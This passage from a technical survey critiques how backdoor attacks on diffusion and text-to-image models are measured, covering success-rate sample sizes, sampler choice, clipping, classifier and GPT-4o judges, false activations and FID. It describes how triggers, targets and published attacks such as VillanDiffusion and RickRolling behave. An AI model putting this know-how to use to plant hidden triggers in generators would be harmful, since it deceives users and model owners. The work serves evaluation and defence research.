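A reported success rate of 100 per cent from 16 images is much weaker evidence of a reliable backdoor than 99 per cent from 10,000, because an attack that fails one time in ten would still succeed on all 16 images about 19 per cent of the time.

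The comparison with VillanDiffusion is stronger. If the two attacks were equally good and 7 of their 32 images failed, there would be only about a 0.7 per cent chance that all seven failures came from the same attack. So 16 images each would be enough to show that one trained model beat the other, but not by how much or whether the advantage would survive retraining. Sampling error also can't explain the 16 per cent that Truong and Le measured for UIBDiffusion, which is far below the lower limit of 79 per cent.

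A small sample could also explain the older faint-noise trigger's SSIM of 0.619 without partial copies. If the target was the hat, the average MSE of 0.0922 fits a model that produced exact copies 62 per cent of the time and missed completely otherwise. Such a model would give seven or fewer successes out of 16 about one time in nine. If Han and colleagues averaged SSIM and MSE over many images but counted successes over 16, the model may have produced no partial copies.

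### The sampler is part of the test

The person generating the images can change the sampler without changing the model. The original DDPM sampler, called the ancestral sampler, is stochastic: it adds a little fresh noise after each denoising step. The same triggered starting noise can therefore produce the target on one attempt and not on the next. A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same image, and testers need new starting noise for each attempt.

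Deterministic samplers can usually take larger steps, so they need fewer of them. Generating ten thousand images takes ten million passes through the network at 1,000 steps per image, but half a million at 50 steps. This makes deterministic samplers useful for large tests, but using them can change the success rate.

Chou and colleagues tried faster samplers on BadDiffusion models with a 10 per cent poison rate. When the stop sign was both trigger and target, in the same position, the average MSE was 0.0095 with the ancestral sampler. It rose to 0.128 with 50 steps of DDIM, which can run with or without fresh noise, and to about 0.13 with 20 steps of two versions of DPM-Solver, which is deterministic. An unpoisoned model scores 0.148, so the faster samplers removed most of the attack's effect. The backdoor was still in the model's parameters, but someone who tested the model only with DPM-Solver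 might have concluded that the attack had failed.

This experiment changed both the sampler and the number of steps. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues isolated the effect of randomness by varying η, the DDIM setting that controls how much fresh noise the sampler adds. As η decreased, MSE rose for BadDiffusion but fell for a VillanDiffusion model trained for deterministic samplers. (One passage in the main text reverses the BadDiffusion result, but the appendix and the paper's theory agree with the version given here.) According to their derivation, the backdoor adds a correction to the network's noise estimate, and a deterministic sampler needs twice as large a correction as a stochastic sampler does, but BadDiffusion teaches the model the smaller one.

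VillanDiffusion lets the attacker choose the correction during training. Chou and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with seven samplers in nine configurations and found that a poison rate of about 10 per cent was enough. Their graphs also show the ancestral sampler, but those results come from the BadDiffusion paper, whose models trained for 50 epochs instead of 100. The gap between the ancestral curve and the others therefore reflects a different attack and shorter training as well as a different sampler.

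Han and colleagues report a 100 per cent ASR for UIBDiffusion with all eleven samplers they tried, although their description of the settings mentions ten. If they used 16 images per sampler and all 176 succeeded, the lower 95 per cent confidence limit would be 98 per cent for the average rate across samplers, but only 79 per cent for any single sampler. They call their trigger universal because it works with every sampler, but a single trained model may not work with all of them, since their training procedure, like VillanDiffusion's, includes a setting for the sampler's randomness. If they trained separate models for stochastic and deterministic samplers, the test shows that an attacker can prepare for either kind, but not that the attack still works when a user downloads one model and runs it with the other kind.

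### Clipping at every step

The sampling program may also clip pixel values, replacing anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. Chou and colleagues discovered by accident that this weakens BadDiffusion. At each step, their program estimated the finished image, clipped that estimate, and used it to calculate the next step. Clipping hardly changed the quality of images generated without the trigger, as measured by FID. The table shows their results for the grey-box trigger.

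| Target | Poison rate | MSE without clipping | MSE with clipping | SSIM with clipping | FID without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 20% | 0.000012 | 0.109 | 0.282 | 8.89 / 8.90 |
| Hat | 70% | 0.000008 | 0.096 | 0.355 | 11.97 / 11.32 |
| Corner pattern | 20% | 0.000148 | 0.050 | 0.329 | 12.86 / 12.99 |
| Corner pattern | 70% | 0.000006 | 0.027 | 0.588 | 28.52 / 28.11 |

Without clipping, the SSIM was at least 0.996 in all four cases, so one line in the sampling program can take the same model from near-perfect success to frequent failure. Chou and colleagues suspect that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and returns the process to its normal course, but they left the mechanism for future work.

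However, the backdoor does not disappear entirely. If the outputs are still either copies or complete misses, the SSIM scores suggest that clipping left about a quarter of the hats intact at a 20 per cent poison rate, and more than half of the corner patterns at 70 per cent. For the hat, the same assumption implies that the failed images had an MSE of roughly 0.15 at poison rates of 5, 20, 30, 50 and 70 per cent. (The MSE printed for 10 per cent doesn't fit, but its exponent appears to be wrong.) The impossible MSE of 14.3 printed for an unpoisoned model with clipping may therefore be 0.143 with the wrong sign in the exponent, rather than a misplaced FID.

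Chou and colleagues repeated the clipping test on VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers and got nearly the opposite result. The MSE stayed low in most cases, so the backdoor still worked, but FID rose sharply. They concluded that clipping is a poor defence for most of these samplers.

The two tests may not have clipped the same thing, though. The formula for BadDiffusion clips the estimate of the finished image, whose values should lie between −1 and 1 anyway. *VillanDiffusion* describes clipping every latent, meaning the partly denoised image. This starts as pure noise, with about 32 per cent of its values normally outside that range. Clipping them would distort ordinary images too, which could explain the worse FID. If the description is loosely worded and the program clipped the estimate, the difference in results comes from the samplers and the attack. Readers can't tell which was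 clipped if a paper reports only "clipping to [−1, 1]".

### What a reported rate has to state

A paper that reports an attack success rate (ASR) should also give the number of successes and the number of triggered images, because 100 per cent could mean 16 images or 10,000. It should state how many models were trained separately and give the rate for each, since an average of three can hide one on which the attack failed. It should also report the sampler, its randomness setting, the number of steps, and what, if anything, the program clipped. If the paper tests several samplers, it should specify whether they all ran on the same trained model.

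Together with the success rule, this fits in a few lines, as in the following invented example:

> Three models trained with different seeds produced 9,712, 8,840 and 9,905 successes out of 10,000 triggered images each. The images were sampled using DDIM with η = 0, 50 steps and no clipping. An image counted as a success if its MSE was below 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

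## Measuring success by what the image shows

If an attacker wants any cat, not one particular photograph, there is no reference image to compare with the output. Researchers then use an automatic judge to check whether each image contains the target. They have used image classifiers, text-image similarity scores and vision-language models as judges. Each makes its own kind of mistake, which affects the measured attack success rate (ASR).

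### Where pixel distance breaks down

Suppose that a tester takes one photograph of a cat as the reference anyway, and that a backdoored model produces an excellent picture of a different cat. Pixel by pixel, the two pictures are more or less unrelated. If pixel values in both have the same mean and a standard deviation of σ, the expected mean squared error (MSE) between them is

σ² + σ² = 2σ²

A plain grey square at the mean brightness has no variation, so its MSE against the same photograph is σ². With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the excellent cat has an MSE of 0.125 and the grey square 0.0625. The grey square is twice as good by this measure, so any threshold that accepts the cat also accepts the square.

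Patches are a partial exception. If the patch always lands in the same corner, the tester can crop the image to that corner and compare pixels there. The crop is needed because a square patch a quarter as wide as the image covers only one sixteenth of it. Even if the model pastes the patch perfectly into a new scene, the MSE against a reference scene with the same patch falls only from 0.125 to about 0.117, because the rest of the image still doesn't match. Cropping stops working when the patch moves around, or when the model blends it over the whole picture and the scene shows through.

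When the backdoor's target is a style, the images it produces can have almost nothing else in common, as with a black-and-white harbour and a black-and-white kitchen. A short program can detect black and white by testing whether the red, green and blue values of each pixel are equal, but no comparable test exists for "oil painting".

In *BlackMirror*, which presents a detector for backdoored text-to-image models, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between images generated from slightly different versions of a prompt, on a scale where identical images score 1. For VillanDiffusion, whose target is a fixed image, the average similarity was 0.94 with the trigger and 0.82 without it. For BadT2I, which changed only part of the picture by turning dogs into cats, it was 0.76 with the trigger and 0.75 without. BadT2I's triggered images were about as varied as ordinary ones, so a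 single reference picture would be of no use.

### Image classifiers

The simplest replacement for pixel distance is an image classifier. TrojDiff, the attack on unconditional models that allows a whole category as its target, uses a classifier to measure the success rate in this case. An image generated from triggered noise counts as a success if the classifier assigns it to the target class.

The typical error comes from the fixed list of labels. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten labels and no "none of these", so it assigns even malformed images to one of the ten classes, and some will land in the target class by chance. The baseline is also higher than in the fixed-image experiments. An unpoisoned generator practically never produces the hat used there, but one trained on ten equally common classes should produce each about ten per cent of the time. If the target is one of these classes, a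 model without a backdoor would therefore score an ASR of about ten per cent. The classifier also can't distinguish a model that produces many different horses from one that has memorised a single horse, since both would score 100 per cent.

The effect of such errors on a reported rate is easy to calculate. Let p be the true share of triggered images that show the target. Let s be the share of these images that the judge recognises, and f the share of the remaining images that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is

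r = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If two attacks have true rates p₁ and p₂, and the judge has the same s and f for both, then

r₁ − r₂ = (s − f) · (p₁ − p₂)

If a judge recognises 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of failures for every attack, the measured gaps in success rate between attacks are a fifth smaller than the real ones, but the attacks stay in the same order. If either rate differs between attacks, the measured gap can be too small or too large, and the order can change.

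Lin and colleagues explain that BadT2I's evaluation uses separately trained binary classifiers. The input is again a triggered image, but the classifier only detects whether the target is present. This suits targets that no ready-made classifier has a label for, such as a particular patch. However, the classifier may learn any difference between its two sets of training images. If all the positive examples come from one backdoored model, it may learn that model's typical colours or blemishes along with the target, and then miss the same target when another attack produces it. Success rates from two laboratories that each trained their own classifier are also hard to compare unless both release their classifiers.

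EvilEdit's evaluation avoids the extra training by using a pre-trained classifier. Lin and colleagues used a pre-trained vision transformer (ViT) in their comparison of attacks. The classifier returns the most likely label for the image, and the tester checks whether that label matches the target.

Someone still has to decide which labels match the target. Many public classifiers use the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which include more than a hundred dog breeds and a few kinds of domestic cat, but no general "cat" label. The bigger problem is that the classifier gives one answer for the whole image. If the target is a cat and the image shows one sitting on a laptop, the classifier may return "laptop", and a successful attack is counted as a failure. This is most likely when the scene is busy and the target is small, which is also when the attack has preserved most of what the user asked for.

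### Similarity between image and text

CLIP, a pair of neural networks, takes a different approach. One network turns a text into a list of numbers and the other does the same for an image. Their training pushes the lists for matching texts and images towards the same direction. For a text list u and an image list v, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

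A tester can compare the triggered image with the user's prompt, and a low score suggests that the image has departed from the request. The tester can instead compare the image with a description of the target, such as "a photo of a cat", in which case a high score suggests success. Both methods give a similarity score rather than a yes or no, so counting successes requires a threshold, as it does with MSE.

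Li and colleagues report average scores comparing images with prompts for several attacks. The last column is calculated from their figures. PaaS, the only attack here not yet discussed, misuses techniques for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures.

| Attack | Target | Without trigger | With trigger | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaaS | dog to cat | 0.316 | 0.213 | 0.103 |
| VillanDiffusion | fixed image | 0.292 | 0.198 | 0.094 |
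| RickRolling | dog to cat | 0.318 | 0.251 | 0.068 |
| EvilEdit | dog to cat | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.040 |
| RickRolling | black and white | 0.320 | 0.292 | 0.028 |
| BadT2I | dog to cat | 0.321 | 0.305 | 0.016 |
| BadT2I | black and white | 0.321 | 0.319 | 0.002 |
| BadT2I | patch | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.000 |

Four of these attacks aim to replace a dog with a cat, and their drops range from 0.016 to 0.103. BadT2I's patch hardly lowers the score. The score evidently reflects how well the whole picture fits the prompt, so changing the animal but not the bed or window around it makes little difference. A small drop can therefore mean that the attack failed, or that it succeeded and left everything else alone. Because the drops are averages, a weak attack that works on only some images can also produce the same figure as a strong one that changes little of each image.

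Single images are even harder to judge by this score. Li and colleagues tried using low CLIP scores to detect triggered prompts. On BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor, this method flagged 56 per cent of triggered prompts and 44 per cent of clean ones, which is barely better than chance.

Comparing the image with a description of the target avoids part of this problem, because a cat in the image then raises the score. But a close-up of a cat probably matches "a photo of a cat" better than a cat on a crowded beach does, so a threshold on this score would tend to favour attacks that throw away the rest of the prompt.

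### A judge that answers questions

Lin and colleagues wanted one method for every kind of target. In the first version of *BackdoorDM*, from February 2025, the judge is GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that accepts images as well as text. The procedure has three steps:

1. List the objects in the prompt.
2. Turn each object into a yes/no question about the image.
3. Put the questions to the judge with the image, and count the positive answers.

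In Lin and colleagues' example, three of four answers are positive, so the image scores 75 per cent. For an invented prompt such as "a dog and a girl with a frisbee beside a bench", the four questions would be whether the image contains a dog, a girl, a frisbee and a bench. An image missing only the frisbee would also score 75 per cent.

Three different measures come out of this procedure, depending on whether the prompt contains the trigger and which questions count.

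*Clean accuracy* measures how much of the requested content appears when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. It is a measure of utility, and the 75 per cent above would be one image's contribution to it.

*ASR* uses only the judge's answer to the question about the target, for images generated from triggered prompts. In a dog-to-cat attack, an image scores 1 if the judge finds a cat and 0 otherwise, and the ASR is the average score.

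*Preservation rate (PSR)* also uses triggered prompts, but it leaves out the target and asks about everything else. If image j comes from a prompt with nⱼ other objects and the judge finds kⱼ of them, the PSR over N images is

PSR = (1/N) · Σⱼ kⱼ / nⱼ

Suppose the invented prompt now contains the trigger and the model draws a cat and a girl beside a bench, again without the frisbee. The attack has succeeded on this image. The image contains two of the three other objects, the girl and the bench, so its preservation score is 2/3.

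This judge can detect a small cat in a busy scene, because each question concerns one object and the objects don't compete for a single label. It also needs no training for each new target. But errors can enter at any of the three steps. If the list omits an object, the judge won't detect its disappearance from the image. The judge may also answer yes for an object that is likely but absent, such as a leash on a dog.

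Lists of objects also leave out how the objects relate. "A dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" lead to the same questions, so an attack that swaps the two would score as perfect preservation. For backdoors that change an action, like the one in *Tuning Just Enough*, the questions would have to cover the action.

### Three ways to turn a dog into a cat

Lin and colleagues used both the image classifier and GPT-4o to evaluate several attacks that replace a dog with a cat. Of these, RickRolling, the earlier attack by Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, changes the text encoder. EvilEdit rewrites a few of the parameters that connect text to image, and BadT2I trains the model on altered pairs of captions and images.

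| Attack | ASR, classifier | ASR, GPT-4o | PSR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% |

The classifier and GPT-4o rank the attacks in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. RickRolling leads EvilEdit by 58 points with the classifier and 36 with GPT-4o, while EvilEdit leads BadT2I by 12 points with the classifier and 21 with GPT-4o. The choice of judge also changes whether EvilEdit succeeds on most images, which it does with GPT-4o but not with the classifier.

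The classifier and GPT-4o disagreed mostly on the attacks that keep the scene. For every 100 cats that GPT-4o reported, the classifier reported 61 for EvilEdit and 62 for BadT2I, which keep the scene, but 99 for RickRolling, which discards it. If GPT-4o was right and the classifier never reported a cat that wasn't there, the classifier missed nearly four cats in ten for the first two attacks and almost none for RickRolling. This pattern is expected from a classifier that gives each picture only one label. RickRolling's triggered prompts all lead to the same request, "A photo of a cat", and a plain picture of a cat is about the easiest image to classify.

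GPT-4o may instead have detected cats that weren't there. If the classifier was right every time, GPT-4o wrongly detected cats in 38 per cent of EvilEdit's images without one, 21 per cent of BadT2I's and 30 per cent of RickRolling's. Those would be poor results on such a simple question, but a partly successful attack may well produce animals that look like a mix of dog and cat, and GPT-4o may have counted these as cats. The classifier missing cats seems the more natural explanation, because it accounts for the nearly identical ratios for EvilEdit and BadT2I, but only people looking at the images could settle the question.

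Random variation in the choice of images probably plays a small part. An undated copy of the project's released results on AlphaNeural, a third-party site, gives four of its GPT-4o success rates to two decimal places, and all four end in a zero. This suggests that each model's rate is based on 1,000 images, since larger samples would usually produce other final digits. With 1,000 images, the 95 per cent margin on EvilEdit's and BadT2I's rates is about three points either way. This margin does not include the uncertainty from retraining the models.

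The last column changes the assessment most. When the trigger is present, RickRolling puts a cat in nearly every image but loses almost everything else in the prompt. A user who asks for a dog catching a frisbee on a beach gets a cat, usually with no frisbee and no beach. Without the trigger, the backdoored model follows prompts reasonably well, since the AlphaNeural copy lists its clean accuracy as 83.4 per cent.

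Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the attacker wanted. RickRolling produced exactly what its target prompt specified, but a user would notice the problem immediately, while a cat with the right frisbee on the right beach could pass for an ordinary mistake. When Li and colleagues measured how alike the images were, RickRolling's cats scored 0.93, close to the 0.94 for VillanDiffusion's fixed image. As a measure of what the model has learned, RickRolling's 96.8 per cent is more comparable to the success rates for fixed images than to EvilEdit's 61.1 per cent.

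A high PSR can also mislead. When an attack does nothing, the user gets the ordinary image, with the dog and everything else in place. According to GPT-4o, BadT2I failed on about 60 per cent of its images, and these failures contribute to its PSR of 82.2 per cent. A model with no backdoor would probably score about as well.

The published averages still put limits on how much of the other content the successful images preserved. Even if the failures preserved all of it, the successes must have preserved at least 56 per cent on average for BadT2I and 76 per cent for EvilEdit. For RickRolling, the successes preserved no more than 5.7 per cent on average, even if the failures preserved nothing.

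A stricter success rule would require both a cat and at least half of the other content in the same image. RickRolling's rate under this rule could be no higher than 11 per cent, because if more images than that had kept half of their content, the average would exceed 5.5 per cent. For EvilEdit, an average of 85.3 per cent is only possible if at least 71 per cent of the images kept half or more. GPT-4o found a cat in 61 per cent of the images. The two groups therefore overlap in at least 61.1 + 70.6 − 100 = 31.7 per cent of them. So EvilEdit beats RickRolling under the stricter rule by at least 20 points, although it trails by 36 under the ordinary one. (This assumes that GPT-4o judged the same images for both measures and that each image counts equally.)

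Papers on object replacement could report such a combined rate directly, since it can be computed from the answers a judge has already given.

### Success as one yes/no answer

Li and colleagues used a vision-language model to label images for testing a detector. Attacks don't always work, so a fair test required knowing which triggered prompts had actually produced the target. For each image, they asked the model whether the target object was present. If the answer was yes, they counted the attack as successful, and otherwise they labelled the image benign. They used similar questions for patches and styles. They don't name the model.

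Their detection results show how often the answer was yes. Half of the test prompts contained a trigger. For BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack, the detector's precision, false positive rate and F1 score (which combines precision with the share of attacks found) all fit a test of 50 images, with 22 labelled "attacked" and 28 labelled "benign". If 25 of the prompts contained a trigger and no clean image was labelled "attacked", the attack succeeded on 22 of 25, or 88 per cent. Li and colleagues describe a test with 200 prompts, which would multiply the counts by four but leave the percentage unchanged.

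GPT-4o's figure for the same kind of attack was 40.3 per cent. Both groups used Stable Diffusion v1.5. Li and colleagues' result is based on only 25 triggered images, but its exact 95 per cent interval runs from 69 to 97 per cent, so the sample size can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may come from the judge, and some may come from the prompts. Li and colleagues asked a language model for short sentences such as "A dog looks up at the blue sky", in which the dog is the main subject and little else happens. Lin and colleagues usually tested with MS-COCO captions, which often describe more crowded scenes. The two groups may also have trained the backdoor differently.

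The same calculation for two rival detectors on the same attack gives 25 attacked and 25 benign images. Li and colleagues seem to have scored their own detector against the vision-language model's labels and the two rivals against the presence of the trigger. If so, the test was not quite the same for all three detectors.

A single question about the target also leaves room for mistakes that have nothing to do with the judge's eyesight. Several of Li and colleagues' own test cases show how:

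- One BadT2I backdoor replaces a motorbike with a "bike". Many English speakers call a motorbike a bike, so a judge could correctly answer yes when the attack has failed.
- One prompt for EvilEdit reads "A small beautiful cat rests beside a sleeping cat", where "beautiful cat" is the trigger and the target is a zebra. A successful image should contain a zebra and a cat. A rule that also required the original animal to be gone would reject it.
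- In the description of VillanDiffusion's settings, the trigger word "kitty" goes with a cat as the target. A clean model would also draw a cat for "kitty". (The results tables pair the cat with "latte" instead, which avoids the problem.)

When testing a replacement attack, such as one that swaps a dog for a cat, asking the judge only whether the image shows a cat counts an image with both animals as a success, even though the model added a cat without replacing the dog. Testers can catch some of these cases by asking the judge the same question about a clean model's images, which gives a baseline for the attack.

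The label and the detector are also not independent. One step of the detector asks a vision-language model about each suspicious object in almost the same words as the labeling question. If the labels came from the same model, both would miss the same objects. An image with a cat that the model overlooked would count as benign, and the detector would get credit for raising no alarm.

A yes/no answer can hide a threshold, too. Inside the model, "yes" and "no" each have a numerical score, ℓ_yes and ℓ_no. Li and colleagues' detector converts them into a confidence:

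confidence = exp(ℓ_yes) / (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no))

A plain "yes" normally means that this confidence is above 0.5, but the detector's limit can be set higher. The detector compares that limit with the average confidence over five images made from varied prompts. For the dog-to-cat attack, raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.999 cut false alarms from 50 to 14 per cent of benign images, but also cut the share of attacks found from 100 to about 91 per cent. Detection is harder than labelling, because the detector has to check several suspicious objects without knowing the target. Still, many of its wrong answers were confident, since even a limit of 0.99 gave false alarms on 28 per cent of benign images, more than half the rate at 0.5. Making a judge slightly stricter would therefore probably leave many of its mistakes in place.

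### Has anyone checked the judges against people?

The February 2025 version of *BackdoorDM* doesn't report checking GPT-4o's answers against human ones, and Li and colleagues don't report such a check for their labels. A classifier and GPT-4o rank three attacks in the same order, which is some reassurance, but this agreement can't show which of the two gives the correct success rate for EvilEdit.

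Lin and colleagues named GPT-4o as the judge in the abstract of their first version, but the abstracts of the July 2025 revision and the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, refer to a "multimodal large language model". The broader term makes sense for a method that should work with any capable model, but it makes it more important to state which model produced a given figure. The released results on AlphaNeural still contain GPT-4o logs and the same RickRolling and BadT2I figures as the February version, which is the source of the dog-to-cat rates above.

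A human check would not need to be large. Two people could look at a random sample of triggered images from each attack, without seeing the judge's answers, and record whether the target is there. The share of real targets that the judge recognised gives s, and the share of the other images that it wrongly accepted gives f. If s is around 90 per cent, about 140 images with the target are enough to estimate it to within five points either way. The earlier formula then works in reverse:

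p = (r − f) / (s − f)

For example, if GPT-4o detected a cat in 90 per cent of images with one and wrongly reported a cat in 10 per cent of images without one, the corrected rate would be 64 per cent for EvilEdit and 38 per cent for BadT2I. The gap would grow from 21 to 26 percentage points.

The sample has to cover each attack separately. A judge that does well on RickRolling's plain cats may do worse on EvilEdit's crowded scenes or on the half-dogs BadT2I may produce, and an average over all three would hide this. Patches also need their own check. In Li and colleagues' test, BadT2I's patch is a picture of Boya Tower, and a model that doesn't recognise the building may answer no to a question about it even when the patch is plainly visible in the corner.

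## Image quality and false activations

A model that draws a cat whatever the user asks for has an attack success rate (ASR) of 100 per cent for a cat target, but it has no working backdoor, because the trigger makes no difference. To show that the trigger causes the target to appear, testers need to run the backdoored model without the trigger and an unattacked model with it. They also need to check that ordinary images are still good, which most of these papers do with the Fréchet inception distance (FID).

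### Two controls for a success rate

Testers can apply the same success rule to four sets of images.

| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked model | natural rate of the target | unattacked-model baseline |
| Backdoored model | untriggered target rate | ASR |

The untriggered target rate measures false activations, in which the backdoored model produces the target without the trigger. The next table shows what different untriggered rates would mean for an attack with an ASR of 95 per cent. The last column assumes that one input in 1,000 contains the trigger.

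| Untriggered rate | Difference the trigger makes | Chance of a target among 20 ordinary images | Share of all target images produced without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 points | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 90 points | 64% | 98% |
| 95% | 0 points | almost 100% | 99.9% |

When the target appears in 5 per cent of images generated without the trigger, the trigger still has a strong effect, but the backdoor is no longer hidden. Most users would see the target within their first 20 images, and nearly all of its appearances would be accidental.

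The unattacked-model baseline shows whether the trigger produces the target even without the attack. If a clean model also produces the target for 95 per cent of triggered inputs, the attack has achieved nothing, even if the untriggered rate is zero. This could happen if the trigger word is "kitty" and the target is a cat. The natural rate matters for common objects because some ordinary prompts ask for cats, and a cat in those images is not a false activation.

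When the target is a fixed image, the baseline is usually close to zero. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) measured it because the paper proposes using a backdoor as a watermark, which would let a model's owner prove that someone had copied it. The watermarked model edits the masked part of a photograph, but produces a picture of a hat if the photograph contains a faint trigger. The paper measured the mean squared error (MSE) between the outputs and the hat for batches of 50 to 1,000 triggered photographs. The average across batches was 0.026 for the watermarked model and 0.452 for a model without the watermark, so the paper suggests a threshold of 0.1 for deciding whether a model is a copy. If every output is either an exact hat or as far from the hat as the unwatermarked model's average, the watermarked model succeeded about 94 per cent of the time.

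In the BadDiffusion experiments, Chou and colleagues ran the same kind of baseline by giving triggered noise to an unpoisoned model. But they assessed the untriggered images only by FID and did not compare them with the target.

### When the model cannot detect the trigger

In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues did make that comparison for their text-to-image backdoors. They generated images from captions with and without the trigger and measured how close each set was to the target. Their results show why the untriggered rate is needed.

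They trained a small add-on to Stable Diffusion for 50,000 steps and left the text encoder unchanged. The training objective had two parts with equal weight. One paired each caption with its own image, and the other paired the same caption plus the trigger with the target. To measure how much a trigger g changes a caption p, they used the cosine of the angle between the encoder's outputs:

caption similarity = cos(E(p), E(p ⊕ g))

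Here E is the text encoder and p ⊕ g is the caption with the trigger appended. A similarity of 1 means the two outputs point in the same direction.

As caption similarity increased, the results with and without the trigger became closer, both in average MSE and in the share of images that passed the MSE threshold. The invented word "mignneko" had low similarity on both the face and Pokemon captions and worked well on both, while "anonymous" worked only on the faces.

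The training objective suggests that a trigger with no effect could still give an ASR of about 50 per cent, which looks like a partly successful attack. If the encoder's output is identical with and without the trigger, the diffusion network receives the same text input for the caption's own image and for the target. Because the objective gives both images equal weight, a network that fitted this data perfectly would produce the target about half the time, with or without the trigger.

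Giving the target's part of the objective more weight would raise the ASR without fixing this. If it had nine times the weight of the other part, the same reasoning gives a target rate of about 90 per cent for both kinds of caption, which would make the model almost useless for ordinary work.

### How FID compares two sets of images

FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The calculation has four steps:

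1. Pass each real image through Inception, an image classifier, and record the 2,048 numbers it computes just before choosing a label. These are the image's features.
2. Do the same for each generated image.
3. For each set, calculate the average of every feature, which gives a list μ, and the covariance of every pair of features, which gives a table Σ.
4. Compare the two averages and the two covariance tables.

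With r for real and g for generated images, the comparison is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula would reduce to

(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. FID therefore increases if the generated images differ from the real ones on average, or if they are more or less varied. A score of 0 means that the averages and covariances match exactly.

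The score depends on which real images the testers use. Chou and colleagues scored BadDiffusion against the CIFAR-10 training images, which they also used for fine-tuning, so further training can bring a model closer to the images used to score it. The score also depends on the task. Li and colleagues report an FID of 1.00 for their clean image-editing model and 12.80 for their clean CIFAR-10 model. The editing model probably scores better mainly because part of each output comes from the original photograph.

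Small samples also raise FID on average, even when a model is perfect. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million different entries, and errors in estimating them count as distance. For CIFAR-10, BadDiffusion's FID uses 10,000 generated images, while Li and colleagues used about 50,000. The text-to-image tests in *VillanDiffusion* used 3,000 captions for faces and the 833 available captions for Pokemon. When there are fewer images than features, the matrix cannot capture variation in every direction.

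Finally, FID depends on the software used to compute it. Programs can use different copies of the Inception network or different methods of enlarging a 32×32 image to Inception's input size. Either difference changes the features that FID compares.

BadDiffusion's results show how large such differences can be. In the paper's first version, the clean pre-trained CIFAR-10 model has an FID of 34.62, but another set of tables gives 14.83 for the same model. The MSE figures for the attacks are almost the same in both sets, so the attacks probably didn't change, and the difference most likely lies in how Chou and colleagues calculated FID. Comparing the clean score from one set with a backdoored score from the other could mislead a reader about how the backdoor affects image quality.

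### Why some backdoored models look better

With the grey-box trigger, Chou and colleagues found that BadDiffusion models had better FID than the clean pre-trained model at poison rates under 30 per cent. With the stop-sign trigger, the backdoored models had better FID at every poison rate tested, including 90 per cent. It seems unlikely that the backdoor itself improved the models' ordinary images.

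A simpler explanation is that the backdoored models had 50 more epochs of training. Testing this requires a clean model with the same extra training on unaltered data. Chou and colleagues trained one but mention it only in a table caption. The next table compares it with their other models, using only the first set of FID figures.

| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| Clean, pre-trained | 34.62 |
| Clean, fine-tuned for 50 epochs | about 28.59 |
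| Ten backdoored models, 5% poison rate, fine-tuned for 50 epochs | 28.66 to 30.12 |
| Two backdoored models, 5% poison rate, trained from scratch | 38.96 and 39.38 |

Fine-tuning without a backdoor improved FID by about 6 points. All ten backdoored models at a 5 per cent poison rate scored between 0.07 and 1.5 points worse than this control. The extra training therefore accounts for the whole improvement at that poison rate, and the backdoor itself worsened FID slightly or not at all.

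The change in FID during fine-tuning also fits this explanation. For the grey box and the hat at a 5 per cent poison rate, FID was 38.48 after 10 epochs, which is worse than the pre-trained model, and 29.21 after 50. If the altered images caused the improvement, it is not obvious why it would appear so late.

At higher poison rates with the stop sign, 20 of 30 backdoored models had a better FID than the fine-tuned clean model, by at most 0.61. This could be a small real effect, or the clean model may have scored slightly worse than usual by chance. The spread of FID over repeated clean runs would show which, but Chou and colleagues report only one figure for the clean model.

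The second set of tables no longer supports this comparison. Its caption still lists the fine-tuned clean model's FID as 28.59, and as better than that of the pre-trained model, which is now 14.83 in the table. The 28.59 evidently belongs to the earlier figures. In the newer figures, the backdoored models score between 8.09 and 9.92 at a 5 per cent poison rate, but there is no score for a clean model given the same amount of fine-tuning.

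*VillanDiffusion* reports that image quality could improve or worsen after backdooring. On CIFAR-10 with the hat target, FID was lower than for clean models at poison rates under 70 per cent. On CelebA-HQ it was 25 to 85 per cent higher, though Chou and colleagues thought longer training would reduce it. If training length can change FID this much, the comparison needs an equally trained clean model, whether the backdoored model looks better or worse.

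### A gap of one point

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks*, Li and colleagues report an FID of 11.76 for a backdoored CIFAR-10 model and 12.80 for a clean one. Extra fine-tuning cannot directly explain this gap, because they trained the backdoored model from scratch for 400 epochs. They don't describe the clean model's training separately, so it is unclear whether both models had the same schedule.

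The gap may also be mostly chance. In another test, Li and colleagues varied the trigger strength for two targets, the hat and the cat. The eight backdoored models had FIDs from 12.35 to 13.01, on both sides of the clean model's 12.80. One of them had the same trigger strength and target as the model with 11.76, but scored 12.44. The poison rates may have differed, but since two such similar models differ by 0.68, an advantage of 1.04 over a single clean model is unconvincing.

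More poisoning made the images worse. FID rose from 11.76 at a 5 per cent poison rate to 14.98 at 30 per cent and 18.31 at 50 per cent. Li and colleagues describe image quality at 50 per cent as comparable to the clean model's, although the FID is 43 per cent higher.

Two of their other comparisons lack a suitable control:

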